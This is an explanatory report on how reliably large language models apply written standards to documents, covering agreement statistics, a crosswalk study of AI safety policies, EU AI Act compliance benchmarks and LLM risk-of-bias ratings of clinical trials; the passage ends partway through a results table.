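# How reliably large language models apply a fixed standard to documents

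## Applying a written standard to a document, and measuring how well it is done

Organisations often judge documents against written standards. Examiners mark essays with a rubric, reviewers rate reports of clinical trials with a tool for detecting bias, and auditors compare a company's security policy with a catalogue of controls. Many organisations now give part of this work to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can process a long document in seconds and produce a rating with a fluent explanation.

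An assessment framework is a written standard that fixes in advance what the assessor judges, on which criteria and on what scale. A criterion is one item of the framework that gets its own judgement, such as one checklist question or one control. Whether a model applies a framework well involves several questions, and getting the same rating twice from a model is poor evidence that the rating is right.

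### What a language model does with a standard

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast collection of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such systems learn patterns from examples; developers don't write the rules by hand. Further training then makes the model an assistant that follows instructions. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

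The prompt is the text that the user supplies and the model continues. For a document assessment, it usually contains instructions, the framework or one of its criteria, the document, and a description of the form the answer should take. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, describes older automated marking systems that developers trained on human-marked answers, often to one particular question. A prompted general-purpose model is not trained this way, so human expertise enters only through the mark scheme and the wording around it. This approach is appealing because one system can be used for every task, with no marked examples to collect. But Williamson also points out that directing a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the scheme into the model. Users therefore need to test each time whether the output follows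 the scheme.

In this report, a model's judgement is the value it outputs for a criterion. Williamson would reserve the word for human deliberation, and that caution is fair. Here it refers only to the output, not to how the model produced it.

### The steps of an assessment

Suppose one criterion in a security framework is that the organisation reviews its staff's access rights at least once a year. The scale has two values, "met" and "not met", and the document is one company's access policy. The assessor, human or machine, has to find the passages relevant to the criterion, work out what the criterion requires, and choose a value. Once every criterion has a value, the assessor combines the values into an overall result.

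The relevant passage is easy to find when a policy has a heading "Access reviews" and the sentence below it names a month. It is harder to find when another company puts the same commitment in an appendix and writes that managers "recertify entitlements" every two quarters, which shares hardly a word with the criterion. A policy that never mentions the subject is awkward to assess, because an assessor can establish an absence only by going through the whole document, and the framework may not specify whether an absence means "not met" or "cannot tell". With very long documents or large collections, users often add retrieval, in which a search picks out passages that look relevant and puts only those in the prompt. A passage that the search misses cannot affect the judgement.

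Interpretation is harder to see, because it isn't recorded unless someone asks for it. An assessor may have to decide whether "regularly" satisfies "at least once a year", or whether a review of administrator accounts counts when the criterion covers all staff. Human assessors settle such questions in training sessions and apply the answers to later documents. A model has the prompt and the patterns it learned in training, and if the prompt doesn't make clear how to treat "regularly", the model will still output a value.

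How hard it is to choose a value depends on the scale. Williamson distinguishes three types of mark scheme. In the first, each question has a single correct answer. In points-based schemes, the marker counts the elements that earn credit. In levels-based schemes, the marker decides which description of quality fits best and then chooses an exact mark within that level. Levels-based schemes leave the most room for reasonable people to differ.

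The values may simply be added, or one bad value may settle the overall rating, as in some tools for rating bias in trials. Small errors add up when the values are combined. If a policy passes only when it meets all ten criteria, and a model judges each criterion correctly nine times in ten with independent errors, it gets all ten right for about 35% of policies. The overall verdict can still be correct by luck, when errors cancel or don't change the outcome. Williamson notes that when a rubric has several criteria, quite different profiles of performance can produce the same total, so two assessors may agree on the total and on little else.

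A standard is harder to apply when the documents vary, because the same criterion can require different work from one document to the next. Research on examiners, which Williamson summarises, distinguishes quick strategies, such as matching an answer against a key or scanning for a required element, from slower ones that draw on subject knowledge. An examiner may be able to match a strong answer that is close to the mark scheme, then have to scrutinise the next answer to the same question because it is long or unexpected. Similarly, a model's success on twenty similar policies is little evidence that it will handle the twenty-first correctly if that one has a different layout and vocabulary and omits half the information.

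### What "reliable" can mean

Repeat consistency is how often the same model with the same prompt gives the same judgement again. It can be imperfect because the software usually picks each token partly at random, and Williamson notes that outputs can vary even at the setting intended to remove the randomness. Agreement between models is how often different models give the same judgement on the same document.

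A model's judgement should also stay the same when a user rewords the standard without changing its meaning, such as by replacing "at least once a year" with "annually or more often". Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measure this as prompt-perturbation spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across several versions of a prompt. A model that is right on 88% of documents with one wording and 71% with another has a spread of 17 points. However, the spread can be zero even when individual judgements change. If two wordings each reach 80% accuracy but fail on different documents, up to 40% of the judgements differ between them.

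Agreement with experts is how often the model's judgement matches the reference judgement, which is made by an expert. The reference judgement can be wrong, and experts also disagree with one another. Voicu (2026) therefore argues in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* that if analysts reach only moderate agreement among themselves on a task, it makes little sense to demand near-perfect agreement from a model.

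Validity is the broadest of these ideas. A judgement is valid if it reflects what the framework is meant to measure. Usage varies, which causes confusion. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, mention that statisticians often call agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement between two ordinary raters "reliability". In educational assessment the word covers more, and Williamson stresses that agreement with human marks alone does not establish validity. For example, a model and an expert may both conclude, correctly, that the access policy promises a yearly review, although nobody at the company has ever carried one out. If the framework is meant to measure how well the company protects its systems, their judgements of "met" agree but are not valid.

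A model can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose that of 100 access policies, 60 set a review interval of a year or less, 25 contain only the word "regularly", and 15 don't mention reviews. An expert decides that "regularly" is not enough and marks 60 policies "met". The model accepts "regularly" and marks 85 "met". If it gives the same results in ten runs, its repeat consistency is 100%, but it is wrong about the same 25 policies every time. A majority vote over the ten runs doesn't help, because voting reduces random error and this error is systematic. A second model trained on similar text may well accept "regularly" too, in which case the two models would also agree perfectly.

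Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give a starker case. An AI judge that did nothing except measure the length of an essay would be highly reproducible, and its marks would have little to do with good writing. (They run a company that sells AI judging of essays, so the warning goes somewhat against their own interest.)

### One hundred documents, worked through

Percentage agreement is the share of documents on which two assessors give the same judgement. Most people use this measure, but it is misleading for many real collections because most of their documents fall into one category.

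Suppose an expert and a model each judge the same 100 documents on one criterion. They agree on "met" for 80 documents and on "not met" for 5. Only the expert gives "met" for another 5, and only the model does for the remaining 10.

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: met | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model and the expert agree on 80 + 5 = 85 documents, so percentage agreement is 85%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. If the model assigned its 90 "met" outputs to documents at random, it would on average match the expert on "met" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and on "not met" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%.

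Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for this chance level:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce. In the example, κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. The model achieved 7 of the 22 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. A model that ignored the documents' contents and answered "met" every time would also agree with the expert on 85 of them.

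A much better model can have the same 85% agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare this table with a balanced one, in which both assessors give "met" for 40 documents and "not met" for 45, and disagree on 15. Chance agreement there is only about 50%, and kappa is 0.70.

In the extreme case, 90 of 100 documents comply and the model answers "met" every time. Agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is also 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Voicu gives a similar example from security work. If 60% of controls belong to one category, a classifier that always outputs that category scores 60% without correctly identifying any of the other controls.

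Three further measures require treating one category as "positive", here "met". Sensitivity is the share of documents the expert calls "met" for which the model also outputs "met". In the first table it is 80 of 85, or 94%. (Voicu uses "sensitivity" to mean whether a judgement changes when a change in the text ought to change it.) Specificity is the share of documents the expert calls "not met" for which the model also outputs "not met", which is 5 of 15, or 33%, in the same table. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of the model's "met" outputs that are correct. In the first table F1 is 0.91.

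An auditor would want to know the specificity, because auditors look for the policies that fall short. This model's specificity is 33%, so it misses two in three of them. The failure is hard to see in F1 when "met" is the positive category. If "not met" is the positive category instead, F1 on the same 100 documents is 0.40.

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that uses the same formula with a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "met" judgments averaged across the two assessors. Here π is 0.875, so the chance term is 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81, while kappa for the same table is 0.32.

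| 100 documents | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 ("met") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 85% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 94% | 33% | 0.91 |
| Balanced collection | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 87% | 83% | 0.84 |
| Model always answers "met", 90 comply | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 | 100% | 0% | 0.95 |

Going by agreement, AC1 or F1, the model in the bottom row is the best of the three. Only kappa and specificity expose it.

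### The quarrel over kappa

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether a low kappa like the one in the first row is a defect of the statistic or a true description. Critics object that kappa changes with the mix of documents even when the assessor's skill does not. If a model is right on 90% of the documents that comply and 90% of those that don't, its kappa is 0.80 when half of the collection complies, 0.59 when 90% complies, and 0.43 when 95% complies. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this paradox, recommends using an alternative such as AC1 once a single outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases. Gwet based AC1 on the idea that assessors are certain about many cases and guess on only some, so a correction for chance should apply only to the guesses.

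Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that Gwet's chance term equals the probability that two independent assessors with the same share of "met" would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes more dominant, which is also when agreement gets easier. In their sharpest example, two assessors each give "yes" to 90 of 100 cases and never give "no" to the same case. They agree on 80 cases, the lowest number possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

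Vach and Gerke seem to be right about checking documents against a standard, because the documents that fail are usually the reason for checking, and a coefficient that gives 0.89 to a model with one fixed answer can't be the main figure. The critics are right, though, that a kappa measured on one collection does not carry over to another. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) say that kappa values can't be compared between studies except in broad terms, and they advise reporting two or more measures. Printing the four counts is better still, because a reader can use them to work out every figure in the table above.

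The verbal labels often attached to these numbers deserve little weight. In 1977 Landis and Koch published a scale that calls a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect", with cut-offs based on their own opinion. Researchers sometimes apply the labels to AC1 as well, which Vach and Gerke reject. In the worked example, this makes the same 100 judgements "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. All of these figures could also shift with another sample of documents, and confidence intervals, which are wider for smaller samples, estimate by how much. The specificity of 33% is especially uncertain because it is based on 15 documents.

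### Scales with more than two values

Many frameworks use a longer scale, such as marks from 1 to 5 or ratings of low, moderate and high. Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements. A gap of three steps counts three times as much as a gap of one with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights.

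Intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical marks. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains the underlying idea as the true variance between items divided by the sum of true variance and error variance. Like kappa, ICC depends on the collection being marked. If the error variance of the marks is 20 and the essays differ widely, with a true variance of 80, reliability is 0.80. If the same marker grades essays of similar quality, with a true variance of 20, reliability drops to 0.50 even though the error variance is still 20.

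ICC comes in ten forms, and the distinction between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" is important for language models. Consistency ignores a constant offset between two markers, while absolute agreement counts it as error. Suppose an expert gives five essays 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 marks, and a model gives each essay ten marks more. The consistency ICC is 1.00, but the absolute-agreement ICC for a single marker is 0.56. If the pass mark is 60, the expert fails two students and the model fails none. The model is therefore good enough for ranking the essays but not for deciding who gets the qualification. If a paper reports "ICC = 1.00" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether the model gave the same marks as the expert or marks that differ by a constant amount.

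Weighted kappa and ICC also penalize central tendency bias, the tendency to give middling scores, which looser measures reward. In the extreme case, a model gives every essay 3 out of 5. It is never more than two marks off, so its average error looks small, but its weighted kappa and ICC are both 0.

### Prompt, model and training data

When the framework and the document stay the same, the judgement can still depend on how the user words the prompt, which model they use and what that model learned in training.

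The prompt can affect judgements in obvious ways, such as by leaving "regularly" undefined, and in less obvious ones. It may matter whether the instruction comes before or after the document. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but did not test, that when a short text is some distance from its instruction, it becomes unclear whether the text is to be classified or continued. Examples in the prompt may pull judgements towards the values in those examples. The order of the answer also matters because the model produces text from left to right. If the prompt asks for the rating before the reasons, the reasons cannot have contributed to the rating, unless the model generated intermediate steps beforehand.

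Models differ in size, in the further training that shapes how they follow instructions, and in how much intermediate text they generate before answering. A provider may also update a model without changing the product name, and Williamson notes that providers don't always announce or explain these updates. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the version tested and the date of the test.

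Training data is the hardest of these influences to examine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and the same could hold for unusual types of document. An older edition of a famous framework may appear thousands of times in the training data, along with other people's commentary, and the model's output may follow that edition where the one in the prompt differs. If expert ratings of the same documents were online before training, the model may reproduce them, and its agreement with experts will look better than it would on new documents. Users can seldom check any of this directly, since developers of the leading models disclose little about their training data, but they can compare results for the same policy in English and in Estonian, or for documents published before and after the model's training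 ended.

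## Comparing AI safety policies under a fixed list of activities

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, April 2026) examines how much the choice of model matters when comparing public policy documents on AI safety. The researchers kept the documents, framework and prompt the same and changed only the model. They work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body. The documents range from research plans to national laws and vary in vocabulary as much as in format, which makes them hard to compare by eye. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes the frameworks for reducing AI risk as fragmented and inconsistent in their terminology.

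Semitsu and colleagues built a tool that produces crosswalks. A crosswalk sets two documents side by side under a shared list of headings to show where they overlap.

### What the score measures

The headings are the 15 categories of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Activity Map on AI Safety* (2025), which the institute derived from two international processes, the Hiroshima AI Process and the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The categories include content authentication and provenance (watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content), data quality, inclusive access, and international cooperation. Each category has a one-sentence description and some keywords.

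For each category, a model scores the similarity of the two documents from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical), with 3 meaning partial overlap. The score does not measure compliance. Two documents that make the same vague promise about transparency could get a 5, while a detailed law compared with a one-line pledge could get a 1. The institute also states that the map does not indicate any activity that organisations should undertake, so the map would not work as a compliance standard.

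Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A low score there means that the framework falls short of the standard, whereas a low score in a crosswalk may not be a flaw, since a research institute's agenda has no reason to resemble a national industrial strategy.

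### From two documents to fifteen scores

The pipeline starts with extraction, in which a model lists the activities in one document. An activity is work in which a specific actor does a defined thing to a specified object. For each activity, the model records a title, a description, a page number and a supporting quotation.

The model then sorts every activity into exactly one of the 15 categories and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.6, it has to mark the activity as ambiguous and name the next-best category. Some activities fit more than one category. For example, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute describes distilling research into standards and protocols that bring international actors together. The model put this under policy and governance frameworks, but international cooperation would also have been reasonable.

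The model compares the documents using a second prompt. For each category, it summarises what each document contains, describes the differences and then outputs the score. The score must be 0 if either document has no activity in the category.

The study compared the UK research agenda with each of nine other documents, including a 2023 White House executive order, the White House's 2025 *America's Action Plan*, South Korea's framework act on AI and a French strategic review. Each model scored the nine pairs in 15 categories, giving 135 scores per model. Semitsu and colleagues used the same Japanese prompt and settings for all five models: Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B. All five are open-weight models and two are fairly small, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do.

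ChatGPT-5.2 extracted and sorted the activities once, and all five models compared the documents using its output. This isolates the comparison step but leaves errors in the earlier steps unmeasured, as Semitsu and colleagues acknowledge. If ChatGPT-5.2 overlooked a passage, all five models worked without it. If it filed a document's only activity on watermarking under transparency, the content authentication category was empty, and the prompt required all five models to give an incorrect score of 0.

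The single-category rule makes such errors more likely, and the published scores contain a possible example. Three experts later scored the research agenda against the 2023 executive order, and all three gave 0 for inclusive access. The same agenda got 3, 4 and 4 in that category against *America's Action Plan*, so it evidently had relevant content. The executive order has a section on advancing equity and civil rights. That section may be unrelated to the agenda's content, or the extraction may have put it in another category.

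### Where the models diverged

Semitsu and colleagues measured agreement between models in two ways. They calculated the standard deviation of the five scores for each category of each pair. They also calculated the mean absolute difference between every two models, which is the average number of points between their scores over all 135 comparisons.

The models diverged most visibly on content authentication and provenance, where average similarity was also consistently low. They also diverged on several categories for a Canadian research programme's annual review, including information sharing, security, and personal data and intellectual property. Average similarity was comparatively high for AI safety science and international cooperation. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 differed strongly, and Nemotron tended to differ from the rest. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that model choice substantially affects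 the outcome even when the prompt and categories are fixed, and they suggest combining several models. They report no repeat runs, so some of the difference could come from individual models giving different results each time they are run.

Semitsu and colleagues observed low similarity and high variability for content authentication. They suggest, but did not test, that some policy concepts may be ambiguous or contested in the models' training data. The zero rule offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a document has nothing on the subject, four models follow the rule and output 0, and the fifth outputs 3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.34, which matches the observed pattern.

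The filled-in sample of the output format in the prompt may also have contributed. Its entry for content authentication shows an empty second document and a score of 0. Some models may have copied that score while others worked from the documents. This explanation is also untested, but it would be easy to check by replacing the sample with one from another category.

### Three experts and thirty judgements

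To check the scores against human judgement, Semitsu and colleagues asked three AI safety researchers to score two of the nine pairs, which compared the UK agenda with the 2023 executive order and with *America's Action Plan*. Each expert made 30 judgements. On average, the models' scores differed from the experts' by between 1 and 2 points on the six-value scale.

Model choice moved this gap more than the choice of expert did. The best and worst models differed by 0.43 points under one expert and by 0.70 under each of the other two, while switching experts for a given model changed the result by about 0.3 at most. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of model choice because there were five models and only three experts, and the range of five values is usually wider than the range of three, by a factor of about 1.4 when both vary equally. That could account for the 0.43 difference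 but is unlikely to account for the two of 0.70.

The experts' scores are a weaker reference than Semitsu and colleagues imply when they describe high agreement. Along with the documents, the experts received the extracted and sorted activities, the generated summaries and the written comparison. Three people who read the same summary will tend to agree more than three people who each work through a long policy, and they are unlikely to notice what the extraction left out.

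The three experts were unanimous on only 8 of the 30 judgements. Three of those eight were zeros, which may only mean that the policy had nothing in that category. On another eight, the standard deviation of the scores was above 1. In *America's Action Plan*, for example, the experts scored security across the AI lifecycle 0, 2 and 3, and international cooperation 4, 5 and 2. One expert gave 0 nine times while the other two gave it three times each, so the experts may have understood the bottom of the scale differently.

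Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa, that handles several raters and gives more weight to large disagreements. Alpha calculated from the published scores is 0.65, which is moderate.

A gap of 1 to 2 points is also hard to interpret without a comparison, and the 90 published expert scores provide some baselines.

| Who or what gives the score | Average distance from an expert's score |
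|---|---|
| Another of the three experts | 0.78 |
| A rater who always answers 2 | 1.11 |
| A rater who picks 0 to 5 at random | 1.78 |
| The five models | between 1 and 2 |

A rater who ignored the documents and answered 2 every time would be off by about 1.11 points on average, near the low end of the models' range of gaps. Of the 90 scores, 21 are exactly 2, 41 are one point away, 25 are two points away and 3 are three points away, for a total of 100 points. Against the third column of scores alone, the constant answer is off by an average of 0.80, which is less than the smallest gap reported for any model. A model with a gap near 2 would do worse than picking scores from 0 to 5 uniformly at random.

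The models' scores may still have been useful, because the average distance does not distinguish a useless score from one that is too high by a constant amount, which would still rank the categories correctly. Semitsu and colleagues call the difference a calibration gap, which assumes that the models got the order roughly right and the scale wrong. A rank correlation or a weighted kappa would have tested that assumption.

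They attribute the gap to the prompt, which lacked a detailed rubric and worked examples. This is plausible but untested, since they ran only one prompt. The experts had no detailed rubric either, only the same six short labels, and they agreed more closely with one another than the models did with them.

The study recommends using the tool to draft summaries and point out possible differences for people to review, not to evaluate policies by itself. That is sensible advice, but the study offers little evidence on that use because its experts rated the similarity of the documents, not the accuracy of the summaries.

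### Other tests on AI governance documents

Interest in automating this kind of work extends beyond crosswalks to auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of leading AI companies automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that the results are reproducible. It also argues that public information alone is not enough for an audit, but every study here that used real documents used only public ones.

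The most informative test so far is the benchmark *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), in which ten models judged compliance with the EU AI Act. Technical documentation of real systems is rarely public, so Marino and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini to write 120 excerpts about invented systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring. The instructions for each excerpt stated whether and how the system should breach one article of the Act. Three people with legal training then scored each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and Marino and colleagues compared each model's judgments with the median of the three scores.

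Weighted kappa ranged from 0.62 for o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score was within one point of the expert median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The models' average errors ranged from 0.45 to 0.78 points. Always answering 3 would miss the individual expert scores by about 1.28 points. This isn't quite the same comparison, because the models were compared with the medians, but the gap is comfortable. A constant answer would also get a weighted kappa of 0, so here the models were clearly responding to the content of the documents.

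In tests by Marino and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3 mini both tended to score too generously. GPT-4o had one of the best rank correlations, 0.84, but its scores were on average 0.46 points too high. o3 mini scored higher than the median expert on 54% of excerpts and lower on less than 2%. An assessor with that tendency would pass systems that lawyers would question. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its scores became less generous, but its results on the other measures got worse.

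The benchmark leaves out some of the difficulty of assessing real documentation, however. Each excerpt is about one article, and the model is given that article, so it has little to search for. A single model wrote all the excerpts, following instructions to plant a violation, and shortcomings in real documentation may be harder to spot. The reference judgements are also uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.65, the same as for the three experts in the Japanese study, and Marino and colleagues call it too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two annotators had opposite biases, and without them alpha rises to 0.79.

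*Unmitigated* (2026) studies how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. It used GPT-5.2 to decide whether a passage from a company document acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of 24 risks. On the yes-or-no decision, the model generally agreed with individual human coders more (kappa 0.64 to 0.88) than pairs of coders agreed with each other (0.43 to 0.72). This reverses the Japanese result, where the experts agreed more with each other than with the model. But the tasks are very different, and a yes-or-no answer about one passage leaves less room for disagreement than a six-value score for the similarity of two policies. After the model classified the passages, a person reviewed its classifications, the quoted evidence and the original files before deciding what each company had acknowledged. This division of labour, which resembles the one Semitsu and colleagues recommend,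 is better at removing false alarms than at finding passages the model missed.

The largest project has the least published validation. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a pilot with the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The team compared five models with six human reviewers on six governance documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) builds on the project's classifications to assess 684 US federal documents. Each document has a score for each of 24 risks, where 1 means no coverage, 2 a brief mention and 3 good coverage.

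Under the scoring rule, a document that describes governance structures does not count as covering the risk "governance failure" unless it explains how those structures might fail. A model that responds to the vocabulary will get this wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports this bias, with the model attributing too much coverage when governance-related language is present. Governance failure was among the most covered risks in the pilot's preliminary findings, and some of that coverage may be an artefact of this bias.

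Small error rates can distort the counts in a collection like this. If 68 of the 684 documents covered some risk, and the model correctly flagged 95% of them but also wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would report about 126 documents, nearly twice the true number. Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive validation and ways to carry the uncertainty of the classifications into the final estimates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* mentions that a systematic validation study is under way and that the team uses spot checks in the meantime. Spot checks can find errors, but they yield an error rate only if someone draws them at random and counts the results.

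*Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) covers files in which software developers set rules for AI coding agents. Three models scored the files on five principles. They agreed on which file was the most complete, but disagreed on how much credit to give for partial compliance. The researchers did not calculate kappa because the models had no shared, calibrated scoring protocol. Some files were under ten lines long and only pointed to another file that contained the rules. The models gave these files 0 when judging them alone, and between 2.0 and 3.5 when judging the rules they pointed to.

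## Rating the risk of bias in clinical trials

Semitsu and colleagues could compare their models with only three experts' scores. Medical research has far more reference judgements, because reviewers have rated the flaws of clinical trials with standard tools for years and published the ratings. Researchers can give a model the same trial report and the same tool, then count how often its rating matches the reviewers'.

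A randomised controlled trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so any later difference between the groups should come from the treatment. A systematic review collects the trials on a question and often pools their results. Doctors and guideline writers rely on the pooled result, which one badly run trial can distort. If the staff who enrol patients can guess which group comes next, they may steer healthier patients towards the new drug, making it look better than it is. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that trials with inadequate randomisation tend to exaggerate the effects of treatments. Reviewers therefore rate each trial's risk of bias. They can rate only the risk because a published report seldom shows whether bias actually occurred.

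### The two Cochrane tools

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, introduced its first tool for assessing risk of bias in 2008, according to *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing the risk of bias* (Savović, Weeks and colleagues, 2014). The tool, now called RoB 1, has seven domains, which are areas where bias can enter a trial. They cover how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether they concealed it from the staff enrolling patients, the blinding of patients and staff (keeping them unaware of who gets which treatment), the blinding of the people who measure outcomes, missing outcome data, selective reporting, and any other source of bias. The reviewer rates each domain as low, unclear or high risk. RoB 1 has no overall rating, so researchers who want one have to choose their own rule for combining the domain ratings.

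RoB 2 followed in 2019. Reviewers rate five domains as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk": the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. For each domain they answer signalling questions, which are narrow factual questions such as whether staff could have known which treatment the next patient would get. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information", and a published algorithm turns them into a rating for the domain. A trial is at low risk overall only if all five domains are, and one high-risk domain makes the overall rating high. Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one outcome at a time, because a trial's data on deaths may be reliable even if its data on pain are not, for example because patients knew what they were taking.

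The extra structure should make ratings more consistent, but it also makes the tool slow and difficult to use. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), three reviewers needed an average of 31.5 minutes per trial. Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) write in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* that, during 19 months as Cochrane editors, they often saw reviewers use RoB 2 in ways its developers had not intended, such as rating a whole study instead of one result. Most reviews outside Cochrane still use RoB 1, according to *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

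### How well reviewers agree with one another

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two studies by Minozzi and colleagues that are usually cited for agreement between raters using RoB 2. In the earlier study, four raters assessed 70 trials on unrelated topics. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.16 for the overall rating. In the later study, four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials on a single topic. Their kappa was −0.15 in a practice round, worse than chance, and rose to 0.42 after they wrote down how to apply RoB 2 to that topic. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since no group practised without written guidance.

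Other review teams agreed even more closely. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, report a weighted kappa of 0.56 among their panel members. Huang's reviewers, who trained together for a week, reached 0.57 on overall ratings in half of their trials. Li's two reviewers, who had each taught evidence-based medicine for more than ten years and agreed on criteria beforehand, gave the same RoB 1 rating in 149 of 161 cases.

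Papers that test models often say that human reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2. Reviewers score that low when they have not agreed on how to interpret the tool, so it is a poor benchmark for trained reviewers. The figure also gets misreported. Rose and colleagues cite human agreement of "16%–81%", where the 16% looks like Minozzi's kappa of 0.16 turned into a percentage. Two people choosing among three ratings at random would agree about 33% of the time, so real agreement of 16% would be worse than guessing.

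### One prompt template on three tools

Several tests of language models are based on one prompt, which Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024) published in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*. They wrote it for a modified version of RoB 1 with ten items. Five of the items cover blinding, one each for patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts. The possible ratings are "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", with no "unclear" option. The prompt gives rules for choosing among them, such as choosing "probably no" when a paper gives no details of how the random sequence was made.

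The team revised the prompt on five trials until the outputs matched the experts' ratings. They then ran 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude twice on each of 30 other trials and combined the four rating options into two, low and high risk. ChatGPT matched the experts on 84.5% of ratings and Claude on 89.5%.

The kappa values above 0.8 in this study measure consistency between a model's two runs, though later papers cite them as agreement with experts. For some items, the kappa for agreement with experts can be calculated from the published rates. For ChatGPT, it is about 0.86 on the blinding of patients, 0.19 on the random sequence and 0.13 on missing outcome data. On missing outcome data, ChatGPT's repeat kappa was 0.87, so it gave nearly the same answers twice, but they bore little relation to the experts' answers.

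The five blinding items, where both models were right about 93% of the time, raised overall accuracy considerably. On the other five items, ChatGPT averaged 76% and Claude 86%. Trial reports tend to state blinding outright, so a model can score well on the blinding items by finding the statement.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, adapted the same template for both official Cochrane tools, RoB 1 and RoB 2. In a preregistered study, they ran four models (o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3) on 200 trials in the spring of 2025. They took 100 trials from ten Cochrane reviews for RoB 1 and 100 from six meta-analyses in leading medical journals for RoB 2, and used the published ratings as the reference judgements.

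| Model | RoB 1: kappa with reviewers | RoB 1: kappa with itself | RoB 2: kappa with reviewers | RoB 2: kappa with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
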